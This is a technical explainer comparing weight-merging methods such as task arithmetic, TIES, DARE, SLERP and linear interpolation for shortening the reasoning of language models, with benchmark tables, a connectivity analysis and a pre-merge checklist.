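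The first two columns of figures below are the study's averages, except the short-reasoning model's token change, which is calculated from the reported lengths. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Average accuracy | Change in tokens | Average without AIME | AIME problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-reasoning model | 32.8 | −77.7% | 38.7 | 1 |
| Long-reasoning model | 54.5 | – | 60.8 | 7 |
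| DPO | 56.7 | −15.0% | 60.0 | 12 |
| Plain average | 48.6 | −34.6% | 52.9 | 8 |
| Task arithmetic | 53.5 | −48.7% | 60.2 | 6 |
| TIES | 54.8 | −53.0% | 59.1 | 10 |
| DARE | 47.3 | −30.6% | 52.1 | 7 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 51.3 | −46.0% | 56.2 | 8 |
| DARE with TIES | 52.4 | −50.4% | 58.2 | 7 |
| LoRE-Merging | 51.6 | −41.6% | 55.9 | 9 |
| Twin-Merging | 50.5 | −35.8% | 55.3 | 8 |

Merging with task arithmetic or TIES cuts response length by about half and keeps average accuracy within a point of the long-reasoning model's. Plain averaging does worse on both counts. The Huawei study therefore recommends task arithmetic and TIES as a way to shorten reasoning that takes little compute.

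The average gives all six tests equal weight, so one AIME problem moves it by more than half a point and one College Math problem by less than a hundredth. TIES beats the long-reasoning model only because it solved ten AIME problems instead of seven. Without AIME, TIES averages 1.7 points below the long-reasoning model and about a point below task arithmetic, and DPO also loses its lead.

Task arithmetic and TIES also lose accuracy on two of the harder tests, which their averages don't show. Task arithmetic scores 4.0 points below the long-reasoning model on MATH500 and 6.0 points, or about 40 problems, below it on OlympiadBench. TIES scores 5.6 and 8.0 points below it on the same tests. Gains on other tests make up for these losses in the averages, particularly on Minerva Math, where task arithmetic scores 41.9% and the long-reasoning model 36.4%.

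DARE lowered the average score of every method it was combined with, by 1.3 to 2.4 points. The Huawei researchers found that the drop rate had to stay below 0.5, and they used 0.3. They suggest that the two 7B models are too far apart for DARE, since the differences between their weights greatly exceed 0.002. The error formula above fits this explanation, because large changes produce large random errors even at a low drop rate. The researchers also suggest that random dropping may have removed a few critical changes.

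LoRE-Merging and Twin-Merging both use singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ranked by strength. If a few strong patterns account for most of a task vector, a method can keep those and discard the rest, which reduces interference between the models' vectors. LoRE-Merging estimates a reference model along with these simplified task vectors, so it does not need the true ancestor. Twin-Merging separates knowledge that the models share from knowledge specific to each task. A router normally mixes the two for each input, but the Huawei team left it out and used only the SVD part. Both methods beat plain averaging but fell short of task arithmetic, which the team attributes to the strength of these task vectors not being concentrated in a few patterns. The team also notes that SVD methods seem to do well on hard tests like AIME, but the advantage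 is only one or two extra problems.

Two methods that use calibration data, AIM and Sens-Merging, scored slightly higher than any of these merges, with similar savings in length.

### How often the merged models check themselves

The Huawei researchers also looked for signs of self-checking. They counted a response as reflective if it contained "wait", "re-examine", "recap", "double-check", or a phrase like "let me check" or "let me verify". By this measure, about 99% of the long-reasoning model's responses were reflective, and almost none of the short-reasoning model's were.

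| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | Average, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-reasoning model | 98.3 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 100 | 99.1 |
| Plain average | 27.3 | 89.6 | 97.1 | 100 | 84.4 |
| Task arithmetic | 56.7 | 83.6 | 73.9 | 76.7 | 75.6 |
| TIES | 19.2 | 36.2 | 16.9 | 50.0 | 30.5 |
| LoRE-Merging | 42.0 | 92.6 | 93.8 | 96.7 | 85.8 |

Merged models with responses of similar length can differ considerably in how often those responses include reflection. On MATH500, task arithmetic averages 1,617 tokens and scores 83.4%, while TIES averages 1,493 tokens and scores 81.8%, but reflection is more than twice as common with task arithmetic. Some merges seem to save tokens by checking less within each response. For example, 93% of LoRE-Merging's MATH500 responses still include reflection, but reflection keywords appear only 2.5 times per response, compared with 11.1 times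 for the long-reasoning model. The TIES merge more often produces responses with no explicit checking.

Reflection does not guarantee accuracy. The plain average reflects in 84% of its responses but is nearly five points less accurate than task arithmetic. Within MATH500, the merged models reflect more on harder problems, which the Huawei study interprets as adapting to the question. This pattern holds only loosely across tests for TIES, which reflects slightly less often on Minerva Math (38% accuracy) than on GSM8K (91%). The keywords also miss checking that a model phrases differently, so a low count may partly be due to a change in style.

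### When there is only one task vector

Task arithmetic and TIES assume at least two fine-tuned models and a separate ancestor. A long-to-short merge often has only two models in total. DeepSeek made the 7B long-reasoning model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the short-reasoning parent is itself the natural reference model. Its task vector is then its own weights minus its own weights, which is zero everywhere. Task arithmetic reduces to

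merged = short + α × (long − short) = α × long + (1 − α) × short

This is interpolation with λ = α. TIES also reduces to trimming and scaling, because a single non-zero task vector has no sign conflicts for the election step to resolve.

*Multi-objective Evolutionary Merging Enables Efficient Reasoning Models* (Iacobelli, Minut and colleagues, 2026) makes both points about the same pair of models. *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs* (Xia, 2026) likewise describes the problem as merging a base model with a reasoning model. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) defines the merge with a single task vector from the start.

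It is less certain whether the Huawei team set up its own merge this way. The appendix lists α = 0.7 for task arithmetic but does not name a reference model. The main text describes α as each model's share in the merge, with values above 0.5 giving the long-reasoning model the larger role. That description fits interpolation with λ = 0.7. It would still fit if the reference were an older ancestor, such as the general-purpose model from which Qwen developed Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as long as the two factors were 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1.

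Yang and colleagues' sweep of the same pair of models offers a partial check on the Huawei results. In the sweep, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 improved MATH500 accuracy by 4.6 points. In the Huawei results, moving from plain averaging to task arithmetic improved it by 5.2 points. The merges at 0.7 also had similar token use on that test, with 55% as many tokens as the long-reasoning model in the sweep and 57% as many in the Huawei results.

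The AIME results fit less well. AIME responses got longer between 0.5 and 0.7 in Yang and colleagues' sweep, but in the Huawei study they fell from 5,965 tokens with averaging to 3,595 with task arithmetic. The lower token cap may explain part of this, but probably not all. The Huawei study also reports that length generally rises with α, yet its task arithmetic merge gives shorter responses than its plain average on five of the six tests. This is not decisive, because length did not always rise with λ in the Qwen3-4B sweep.

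The Huawei team's task arithmetic at 7B was probably interpolation with λ = 0.7. If so, their comparison of averaging with task arithmetic only compares two mixing weights. The 4.9-point gap in average accuracy then reflects the choice of λ and is not evidence that task arithmetic is the better algorithm. The study treats averaging as a special case of task arithmetic, but its summary presents task arithmetic as a more advanced method.

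TIES is still a distinct method with only one task vector, because it treats large and small changes differently. The appendix gives a "trim ratio" of 0.8 and α = 1.0 for the 7B pair, but it is unclear whether TIES keeps or drops that share of the changes. Keeping 80% at full strength would probably reproduce most of the long-reasoning model's behaviour, including its length. Dropping 80% matches the default Yadav and colleagues recommend and fits the short responses better.

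If this reading is right, the TIES merge has the long-reasoning model's values for the 20% of weights that changed most and the short-reasoning model's values for the rest. That might be why it reflects so much less often than the other merges, although nobody has tested the connection.

The choice of starting model also matters in TIES merging. Iacobelli and colleagues measure the task vector in the opposite direction, from the long-reasoning model to the short-reasoning one, so trimming resets parameters with small changes to their values in the long-reasoning model. Direction makes no difference in plain interpolation, but reversing it in a TIES merge with the same settings produces a different model.

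### The opposite ranking on Qwen3-4B

The Hong Kong study ran a similar comparison on the two Qwen3-4B specialists, and plain interpolation performed best. Neither parent is the ancestor of the other, so task arithmetic and TIES need a third model as a base. The researchers tried two, the older hybrid Qwen3-4B and the pretrained Qwen3-4B-Base. They took the settings for these methods from the Huawei study.

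They also tested SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, which follows an arc between two weight vectors instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between the vectors and t the share of the long-reasoning model, the formula is

merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × short + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × long

The plain average of two equal-length vectors that point in different directions is shorter than either vector, and SLERP corrects for this. At t = 0.5, SLERP gives the plain average divided by cos(Ω/2), where Ω is the angle between the vectors. The result is 41% longer than the plain average if the vectors are at right angles, but only 0.4% longer if they are 10 degrees apart. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025), a paper on merging safety filters, uses SLERP for nearly collinear weights, where it barely differs from linear interpolation.

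| Method (reference model) | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME tokens | Think-tag rate on AIME | IFEval accuracy | GPQA accuracy | GPQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic (hybrid) | 61.7 | 16,594 | 0.5 | 39.0 | 57.4 | 22,042 |
| Task arithmetic (pretrained) | 69.6 | 18,339 | 43.0 | 76.3 | 60.7 | 12,450 |
| TIES (hybrid) | 61.5 | 11,159 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 63.8 | 7,369 |
| TIES (pretrained) | 62.7 | 12,024 | 15.6 | 57.0 | 63.7 | 8,309 |
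| DARE | 61.4 | 11,231 | 38.0 | 62.8 | 64.4 | 7,215 |
| SLERP | 62.6 | 10,944 | 60.4 | 68.7 | 65.2 | 7,523 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.5 | 62.5 | 11,189 | 59.6 | 68.8 | 64.5 | 7,548 |
| Interpolation, λ = 0.8 | 80.5 | 17,574 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 66.2 | 8,427 |

Interpolation at 0.8 has the best accuracy on all three tests. On AIME, it beats the next-best method, task arithmetic with the pretrained reference, by 10.9 points. The Hong Kong study concludes that a well-chosen interpolation beats more sophisticated merging.

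Task arithmetic does very badly in places. With the hybrid as reference, it scores less than half as much on IFEval as either parent, and on GPQA-Diamond it writes more than twice as much as the long-reasoning parent. The scaling factor is a likely reason. The Hong Kong researchers' formula multiplies both task vectors by the same α, and the Huawei value is 0.7. Together these give

merged = 0.7 × long + 0.7 × short − 0.4 × reference

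With a single task vector, α = 0.7 gives a 70/30 mix. With two, the same α puts the merged model beyond the midpoint of the parents, by 40% of the distance from the reference to that midpoint. The study does not give its α explicitly, but the factors cannot have summed to 1, because the reference would then have cancelled out and the two task arithmetic rows would be identical.

The overshoot also explains why the choice of reference matters so much for task arithmetic. The merge subtracts part of the reference, so a different reference moves the weights in a different direction. The hybrid can itself think with tags, so subtracting part of it may weaken that behavior and lower the think-tag rate to 0.5%. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the merge that uses the pretrained reference, which closes its thinking in 43% of AIME responses.

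The Hong Kong researchers report that the hybrid is the worse reference for both task arithmetic and TIES. This holds for task arithmetic on all three tests but not for TIES, where using the hybrid as the reference gives 9.5 points more on IFEval and nearly the same accuracy on the other two tests.

For the larger pair, Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the pretrained reference raises task arithmetic's score on AIME from 63.4% to 79.8% but lowers it on GPQA-Diamond from 65.9% to 43.8%. No reference is reliably better. Interpolation does not require choosing one.

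### How much of the difference is tuning

The Hong Kong comparison gave interpolation an advantage. The researchers tried many values of λ and reported the best ones on the same tests, while each of the other methods used one setting that the Huawei team had chosen for different models. Most of those settings also treat the two parent models equally, so λ = 0.5 is the natural comparison.

At λ = 0.5, the advantage disappears. SLERP, TIES with either reference, DARE and plain averaging all score between 61.4% and 62.7% on AIME, and their average lengths differ by at most about 1,100 tokens. The same is true of the 30B pair, where TIES with the hybrid reference scores 73.5% on AIME with 11,609 tokens and plain averaging scores 73.6% with 11,294.

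The algorithms should produce roughly this result on such similar models. The two Qwen3-4B specialists are closer to each other than to either reference, so their task vectors probably agree on most large changes. Where they agree, TIES averages them, and with α = 1 the result is close to the plain average. SLERP, presumably run at its halfway point, also gives nearly the plain average when the two vectors are nearly parallel.

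Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 18 points on AIME, far more than any difference between SLERP, TIES, DARE and averaging. So on Qwen3-4B, the choice of λ explains most of interpolation's lead. Task arithmetic's poor results seem to come from a different tuning problem, a scaling factor that no longer suited the setup.

Tuning also narrowed the gap between methods in the original TIES experiments. Yadav and colleagues merged versions of an image model, ViT-B/32. With fixed default settings, TIES scored 72.4% and task arithmetic 60.4%, a gap of 12.0 points. When they tuned both methods on validation data, the scores were 73.6% and 70.1%, a gap of 3.5 points. TIES still scored higher, but those merges combined models for separate tasks, where conflicts between task vectors are more of a problem.

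The Huawei study has the reverse imbalance. Its TIES settings vary with model size, which suggests that the team tuned them, while plain averaging has no setting to tune. The researchers report that changing α by 0.1 typically shifts the overall score by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Task arithmetic and TIES differ by 1.3 points in their table, so a slightly different α could have closed the gap.

Iacobelli and colleagues compared the methods more fairly by giving each its own evolutionary search, which generates merges, keeps the best and varies them to produce new ones. Each search ran for ten generations of 20 candidates, scored every candidate on 50 problems and favoured merges that no other candidate beat on both accuracy and length. The search varied only λ for interpolation, and both λ and the share of changes to keep for TIES. A third version allowed multipliers that don't add up to 1. Interpolation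 gave the most robust results across model sizes, so the team used it for its main experiments.

At 7B, with the same six tests as the Huawei study, that search found several useful trade-offs:

| 7B model | Average accuracy | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Long-reasoning model | 59.2 | – |
| Most accurate merge | 59.6 | −39% |
| Intermediate merge | 58.4 | −58% |
| Shorter merge | 57.0 | −68% |
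| Shortest merge | 51.1 | −72% |

The team also reran the fixed Huawei methods. Task arithmetic lost 0.7 points of accuracy and saved 38% of the tokens. The intermediate merge saved another 20 percentage points at almost the same accuracy. Averaging lost 4.5 points, but at 1.5B it did better than task arithmetic. A fixed recipe that does well on one pair of models can therefore do poorly on another, even within the same family.

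These figures have weaknesses too. Each model attempted each problem only once, and the intermediate merge solved three fewer AIME problems than the long-reasoning model. The long-reasoning model also averages 59.2% here but 54.5% in the Huawei study, which used the same tests, evaluation toolkit and token cap. This 4.7-point gap for the same model is larger than most of the differences between merging methods.

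When merging a new pair, this favours searching carefully over λ before trying more elaborate methods. TIES may still be worth trying after that, particularly where very short responses matter, because its 7B merge gave shorter responses than task arithmetic or averaging. It should get as many trial settings as interpolation, including unequal weights for the two parents. The Hong Kong comparison did not test TIES with unequal weights, so it does not show whether a TIES merge weighted 80 to 20 would match interpolation at λ = 0.8.

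## Checking that two models can be merged

Searching over λ helps only if some of the merges between the two parents work. The Huawei recipes that halved response length at 7B did much worse on other pairs of models. One merge got three quarters of grade-school problems wrong, and another produced longer responses than its long-reasoning parent. A few checks can catch such failures early, and they are easier to interpret with some understanding of why mixing weights works.

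### Why mixed weights can work

Averaging the weights of two good models isn't guaranteed to produce a good model. One reason is that a network's units, called neurons, have no natural order. Suppose one network uses its first neuron to detect digits and its second to detect question marks, while another network has them the other way round. The two networks can produce identical outputs, but averaging them gives two neurons that each respond weakly to both. *BUMP* (2026), a paper on interpolating networks, cites work from 2023 in which reordering one network's neurons to match the other's can make the mixes work.

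Models with a common ancestor start with their neurons in the same order, and fine-tuning probably leaves most of that order intact. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much training two networks must share before their weights can be mixed without losing accuracy. They partly trained an image classifier, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. They then tested 30 evenly spaced mixes of the copies' weights. If the copies separated at the start of training, the error of the middle mixes rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network. If they separated after 3% of training for the small ResNet-20, or 20% for the larger ResNet-50, every mix worked about as well as the copies.

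This property is called *linear mode connectivity*: loss stays low along the straight line between two models. Loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, it is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The usual measure is the height of the barrier between the models:

barrier = highest loss on the line − average loss of the two parents

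A barrier of zero means that loss on the line between the parents never rises above their average loss (*Model Merging*, 2026). Frankle and colleagues measured the barrier in error rate instead of loss and treated any barrier under 2% as zero.

The formula assumes that the parents are about equally good, which is rarely true of a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model on hard problems. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, give a version that compares each mix with a weighted average of its parents. Applied to accuracy, it becomes

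shortfall = λ × (long-reasoning accuracy) + (1 − λ) × (short-reasoning accuracy) − merged accuracy

If the parents score 50% and 90%, for example, a plain average that scores below 70% has a shortfall.

Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are less likely to have a barrier between them, but they can still have one. Earlier work on image classifiers had suggested that such models are always connected. Juneja and colleagues tested this on copies of BERT, an early language model, that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. One task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. The copies did about equally well on ordinary test questions, but some relied on a shortcut and accepted any second sentence that reused the words of the first. For example, they would accept that "the lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "the judge thanked the lawyer". Mixing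 two models worked if both used the shortcut or neither did, but the loss rose between a model that used it and one that didn't.

The size of the weight changes matters too. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports that fine-tuning a small image classifier in large steps can create a barrier between the fine-tuned and pretrained versions.

### What a cosine above 0.99 establishes

In the DAMI paper, Yang and colleagues argue that their Instruct and Thinking models are linearly connected because the cosine similarity of their weights exceeds 0.99 in every layer. *AttnDiff* (2026), a paper on detecting copied models, gives the formula for two weight vectors A and B:

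cosine = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Here A · B is the sum of the products of matching weights, and |A| is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

A cosine similarity of 0.99 is a lenient standard for fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning adds a change that is at right angles to the original weights and r times as long, the cosine between the original and fine-tuned weights is 1/√(1 + r²), so a cosine of 0.99 allows a change 14% as long as the original weight vector. If two models made such changes in exactly opposite directions, each 5% as long as their ancestor's weight vector, their cosine with each other would still be 0.995. Because the inherited weights dominate the cosine, models fine-tuned from the same ancestor usually score close to 1 whether or not they merge well.

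High similarity is good evidence that two models share an ancestor. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) compares fingerprints computed from the weights rather than raw cosines. Related models scored at least 0.97, and unrelated ones at most 0.23. But very long further training can hide a relationship. *REEF* (2024) reports a different weight-based score that fell to 0.50 for a descendant of Llama-2-7B trained on 13 billion more tokens, and to 0.255 for one trained on 500 billion more.

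The closeness of two models' weights does not establish whether the models are connected. When Frankle and colleagues changed the point in training at which copies of a network separated, the copies went from unconnected to connected, but neither the cosine similarity nor the straight-line distance between them changed distinctly at that transition. The connected copies of ResNet-20 were still separated by more than half the distance the network travels in all of its training. In heavily pruned networks, however, distance fell along with the barrier, and Juneja and colleagues found that distance behaved much like their own connectivity measure. These results do not support a fixed threshold such as 0.99.

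The DAMI paper's appendix defines connectivity by loss but infers it from shared ancestry. The argument is that both models stay in the same low-loss region as their pretrained ancestor, so the line between them stays there too. This assumes that the region is roughly convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. The BERT results are a counterexample to the general rule that models with a shared ancestor are connected.

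Yang and colleagues also count a barrier only where loss rises above that of the worse parent, a test that is easy to pass when one parent is weak. Applied to accuracy, the same standard would find no barrier in their plain average of the DeepSeek-R1 7B pair, even though on AIME 2024 that merge did no better than the short-reasoning parent and its outputs were ten times as long.

The accuracy results at fixed mixing weights are better evidence than the cosine, because they come from testing models on the line between the two parents. On mathematics, the two Qwen3-4B models look well connected. But on IFEval, the plain average of the same pair scored 68.8% in the Hong Kong sweep, about 16 points below the parents' average of 85%. The cosine between the two models is the same for every test, so it can't predict that a merge will work on one test and fail on another.

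### Distances within the Qwen3-4B family

The Hong Kong study used a score called σ, from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, to measure how much the weights of the Qwen3-4B models differ. A smaller σ means the weights are more similar.

| Pair | σ |
|---|---|
| Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 | 0.0269 |
| Pretrained base and hybrid | 0.0326 |
| Pretrained base and Instruct-2507 | 0.0562 |
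| Hybrid and Instruct-2507 | 0.0589 |
| Hybrid and Thinking-2507 | 0.0633 |
| Pretrained base and Thinking-2507 | 0.0638 |

The two specialists, Instruct and Thinking, are about twice as close to each other as either is to the hybrid or the base. The researchers suggest that the Thinking model may descend from the hybrid, because it is closer to the hybrid than to the base. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only 0.0005 and the Instruct model is slightly closer to the base.

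A model's distance from the Thinking model did not predict how well the two would merge. The hybrid and the base are almost equally far from the Thinking model, but merging with the hybrid scored 14 points higher on AIME 2025. How the other model was trained seems to matter more than its distance.

### Two kinds of failure in the Huawei study

The Huawei study averaged pairs of models at four sizes and tested all sizes except 7B on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024. It also tried QwQ-32B, a long-reasoning model that Qwen developed from Qwen2.5-32B. In the table below, R1 stands for DeepSeek's distilled model of the given size. Each cell gives the accuracy of the plain average, followed by its difference from the two parents' mean accuracy, calculated from the published scores.

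| Pair | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and R1-1.5B | 26.6 (−49.8) | 12.2 (−40.7) | 0.0 (−10.0) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-7B | 81.6 (−7.5) | 78.2 (+8.4) | 26.7 (+13.3) |
| Qwen2.5-14B and R1-14B | 91.5 (+0.2) | 88.2 (+20.1) | 46.7 (+20.0) |
| Qwen2.5-32B and R1-32B | 93.6 (−0.4) | 89.2 (+16.9) | 66.7 (+33.3) |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 96.0 (+1.8) | 90.4 (+17.3) | 56.7 (+23.3) |
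| R1-32B and QwQ-32B | 47.7 (−48.2) | 55.4 (−34.6) | 50.0 (−10.0) |

The 1.5B average and the average of the two long-reasoning 32B models collapse. The 14B and 32B averages with a Qwen2.5 partner keep their accuracy, but their outputs are hardly shorter than those of the long-reasoning parent. These two problems probably have different causes.

**The 1.5B pair.** Other merging methods did far better than averaging at this size:

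| 1.5B model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | Reflective responses, of 1,319 | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-reasoning | 75.9 | 118 | 0 | 36.2 | 411 | 0.0 |
| Long-reasoning | 76.8 | 2,744 | 1,315 | 69.6 | 4,510 | 20.0 |
| Plain average | 26.6 | 3,429 | 774 | 12.2 | 3,891 | 0.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 74.5 | 550 | 24 | 62.6 | 1,619 | 10.0 |
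| TIES | 75.9 | 394 | 24 | 64.2 | 1,102 | 10.0 |
| LoRE-Merging | 64.1 | 764 | 118 | 50.8 | 2,248 | 6.7 |
| Sens-Merging | 81.3 | 340 | 9 | 69.8 | 853 | 16.7 |

On GSM8K, the averaged model wrote more than its long-reasoning parent and was right about a third as often. More than half of its responses contained a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check". Across the five merges, more reflection went with lower accuracy, and the Huawei researchers conclude that these "false reflections" lead to wrong answers. But the cause may run the other way, since a model whose reasoning has already gone wrong may write "wait" again and again without getting closer to an answer.

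The study also concludes that long reasoning is hard to transfer to small models through merging. That fits the task arithmetic and TIES results on AIME, where each merge solved three problems and the long-reasoning parent solved six. But Sens-Merging, which uses calibration data to weight layers separately, matched the parent on MATH500 with 81% fewer tokens and solved five AIME problems. Later work with layer weights also made gains at 1.5B. The plain average may not always collapse for this pair either, because averaging did better than task arithmetic when Iacobelli and colleagues reran the Huawei recipes at 1.5B.

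**The 14B and 32B pairs.** At these sizes it was harder to make responses shorter without losing accuracy on AIME.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 91.9 | 89.0 | 50.0 | – |
| Plain average, 14B | 91.5 | 88.2 | 46.7 | +14.7% |
| Task arithmetic, 14B | 94.1 | 85.4 | 33.3 | −5.0% |
| Task arithmetic at 0.3, 14B | 93.1 | 81.8 | 20.0 | −58.6% |
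| TIES, 14B | 93.4 | 84.6 | 26.7 | −8.7% |
| AIM with TIES, 14B | 93.0 | 86.4 | 50.0 | −4.8% |
| Sens-Merging, 14B | 94.2 | 89.4 | 53.3 | +8.6% |
| R1-32B | 95.7 | 89.2 | 60.0 | – |
| Plain average, 32B | 93.6 | 89.2 | 66.7 | −7.1% |
| Task arithmetic, 32B | 95.5 | 87.6 | 50.0 | −19.0% |
| TIES, 32B | 95.4 | 87.8 | 43.3 | −27.9% |

At 14B, the plain average produced longer responses than R1-14B on all three tests. Lowering the task arithmetic coefficient to 0.3 cut the length by more than half, but the merged model lost 30 points on AIME, or nine problems. If the short-reasoning model was the reference, this coefficient is the same as λ = 0.3. The study reports no results between this setting and the plain average. Length changes greatly over that range, so a better trade-off might exist near 0.4.

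Merging the two 14B models also produced far more reflection than either parent shows. On GSM8K, R1-14B reflected in 24 of its 1,319 responses and the other parent in 2, while the task arithmetic merge reflected in 861 and the TIES merge in 991. Both merges were about two points more accurate than R1-14B. R1-14B probably answers most of these easy problems directly, and merging seems to disrupt whatever makes it do so.

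**Two long-reasoning parents.** R1-32B and QwQ-32B score 95.7% and 96.1% on GSM8K, but the model made by averaging their weights scores 47.7%. The merge fails even though both models descend from Qwen2.5-32B and each gives a working model when averaged with it, so common ancestry does not guarantee connectivity. The Huawei researchers attribute the failure to a large difference between the two models' weights, which they think comes from different training. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1-32B on worked solutions, while Qwen trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning.

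The pattern of losses is strange, though, because the merge lost 48 points on GSM8K, the easiest test, and only 10 on AIME, where it still solved half the problems. A model that can solve AIME problems should be able to do grade-school arithmetic. Its GSM8K responses averaged 495 tokens, fewer than either parent's, so it may have stopped too soon or given answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. This is a guess, but a mismatch between the parents' chat formats could cause either problem.

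Adding Qwen2.5-32B as a third model in the average restored GSM8K to 94.9% and MATH500 to 89.6%. The Huawei study takes this as a sign that a pretrained model plays a critical role in merging. In terms of task vectors measured from Qwen2.5-32B, the two averages are

two models: reference + 1/2 × (R1 vector + QwQ vector)

three models: reference + 1/3 × (R1 vector + QwQ vector)

Including the pretrained model in the average just shrinks the combined step by a third, and task arithmetic with α = 1/3 gives exactly the same weights. It also only partly repairs the merge. On AIME, the three-model average scored 40.0%, below the broken merge and both long-reasoning parents, which each scored 60.0%. Its AIME responses were also longer than R1-32B's, so it isn't useful for shortening reasoning.

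### Size, accuracy gap or training history

The Huawei study reports a strong link between model size and how well merging works, but its results don't follow a simple trend. The savings from TIES fell between 7B and 14B, then grew from 8.7% at 14B to 27.9% at 32B. Between 7B and 14B, the partner also changed from a mathematics specialist to a general-purpose model.

The Hong Kong results on Qwen3-30B-A3B are further evidence that size is not the only cause. At λ = 0.8, the merge used 14% fewer tokens on AIME 2025 and lost about one point of accuracy. It solved all 30 problems at least once in 64 attempts, while its long-reasoning parent solved 29. TIES at 32B used 19% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 and scored 16.7 points lower, although a score based on 30 answers is very noisy. Merging can therefore shorten a large model's reasoning somewhat with little loss of accuracy. The modest saving still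 fits the Huawei finding that large models' reasoning is hard to shorten. The comparison is imperfect because the 30B model uses only about 3 billion weights per token.

*Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) cites findings that barriers are lower in wider networks and higher in deeper ones. Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper, so these findings don't settle the question of size either.

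The Huawei researchers attribute their 14B and 32B results to the accuracy gap between the parents, which they put at roughly 40 points on MATH500 and AIME. They argue that such a weak parent has little to add. The AIME gaps fit this explanation, at 20 points for 7B, 47 for 14B and 53 for 32B. But the MATH500 gap is nearly the same at 7B (35 points) and 32B (34 points), while task arithmetic shortened MATH500 responses by 43% at 7B and only 17% at 32B. The Qwen3-4B parents also differ by 34 points on AIME 2025, yet they merge well. A small gap doesn't guarantee success either, since R1-32B and QwQ-32B score almost equally on all three tests but don't merge well.

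If a formatting problem didn't cause the merge of R1-32B with QwQ-32B to fail, the most plausible explanation is the models' training history. Training history doesn't explain why the 14B pair's reasoning was harder to shorten than the 7B pair's, because DeepSeek used the same kind of fine-tuning to make the long-reasoning model in each pair.

The larger R1 models also had fewer unnecessary tokens to remove. On GSM8K, the long-reasoning parent averaged 2,744 tokens at 1.5B, 1,062 at 7B, 559 at 14B and 823 at 32B. On AIME, a 10,240-token cap like the one in the 7B tests would hide some of the reduction in length, because a response that shrinks from 20,000 tokens to 12,000 counts as 10,240 both times. Fewer unnecessary tokens and a weaker partner model probably explain more of the 14B and 32B results than size does.

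### What to check before merging

These checks go from cheapest to most expensive. A failure at either of the first two is a reason to stop.

1. **Ancestry.** Look in both model cards for a common starting model. If the cards don't name one, compute the cosine similarity for each layer. Values near 1 suggest that the models are related, and values near 0 suggest that merging will fail.
2. **Architecture and tokenizer.** The number of layers and the shape of every matrix must match. The tokenizer, which splits text into numbered tokens, must also give each token the same number in both models. Each number selects a row of weights, so a mismatch would average the rows of unrelated tokens. Relatives can differ here: one of the Llama-2-7B descendants in the *REEF* tests had an expanded vocabulary.
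3. **Chat template.** This is the text that software wraps around a user's message before the model reads it. If the parents' templates differ, start with the long-reasoning model's template and try the other one on a few prompts. Check whether the template itself adds the opening think tag, because the merged model may behave differently without it.
4. **Accuracy gap.** Run both parents on the intended questions and save their responses. The Huawei researchers found it easier to beat the long-reasoning model on tests where the parents had similar scores, such as GSM8K and College Math, than on MATH500 or OlympiadBench. A large gap is a reason to expect some loss of accuracy, but not to give up on the pair.
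5. **A small trial at λ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8.** Fifty easy questions and fifty hard ones are enough. The sampling error on 50 answers is at most about 7 points, and the collapses in the Huawei study were close to 50.

Of the three mixing weights, 0.8 is included because the merges of both Qwen3 pairs did well there. The midpoint is a natural place to look for a barrier. The low value shows whether output length responds to λ at all, and it can also produce a useful model. In one Huawei experiment, giving the long-reasoning model a weight of 0.2 raised the short-reasoning model's overall score by about 20 points while making its output roughly 25% longer.

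A pair that falls short only at 0.5 may still work at another value. The Qwen3-4B merge, for example, fails on IFEval at 0.5 but works at 0.8. If accuracy is far below the weighted average of the parents at all three values, trying another partner is more likely to help than testing more closely spaced values. If accuracy holds at 0.5 and 0.8 but the responses stay long, as they did at 14B, the next value to try is 0.4.

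The responses saved in step 4 can also be used to test connectivity directly, by computing each mix's loss on a few hundred of them. This requires no new text, so testing ten or more values of λ takes little compute. A clear rise in loss at intermediate values of λ suggests the models may not merge well. A flat curve is less conclusive. A missing think tag is one token among thousands, so it barely changes the average loss even when it makes the whole answer count as wrong.

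## Giving each layer its own weight

Interpolation applies the same λ to every layer, while several newer methods choose a separate layer weight for each one. With a layer weight of 0.8, each merged parameter in that layer is 0.8 times the long-reasoning model's value plus 0.2 times the short-reasoning model's. In the reported results, these methods all have higher average accuracy than a single λ, usually with responses of similar length or shorter.

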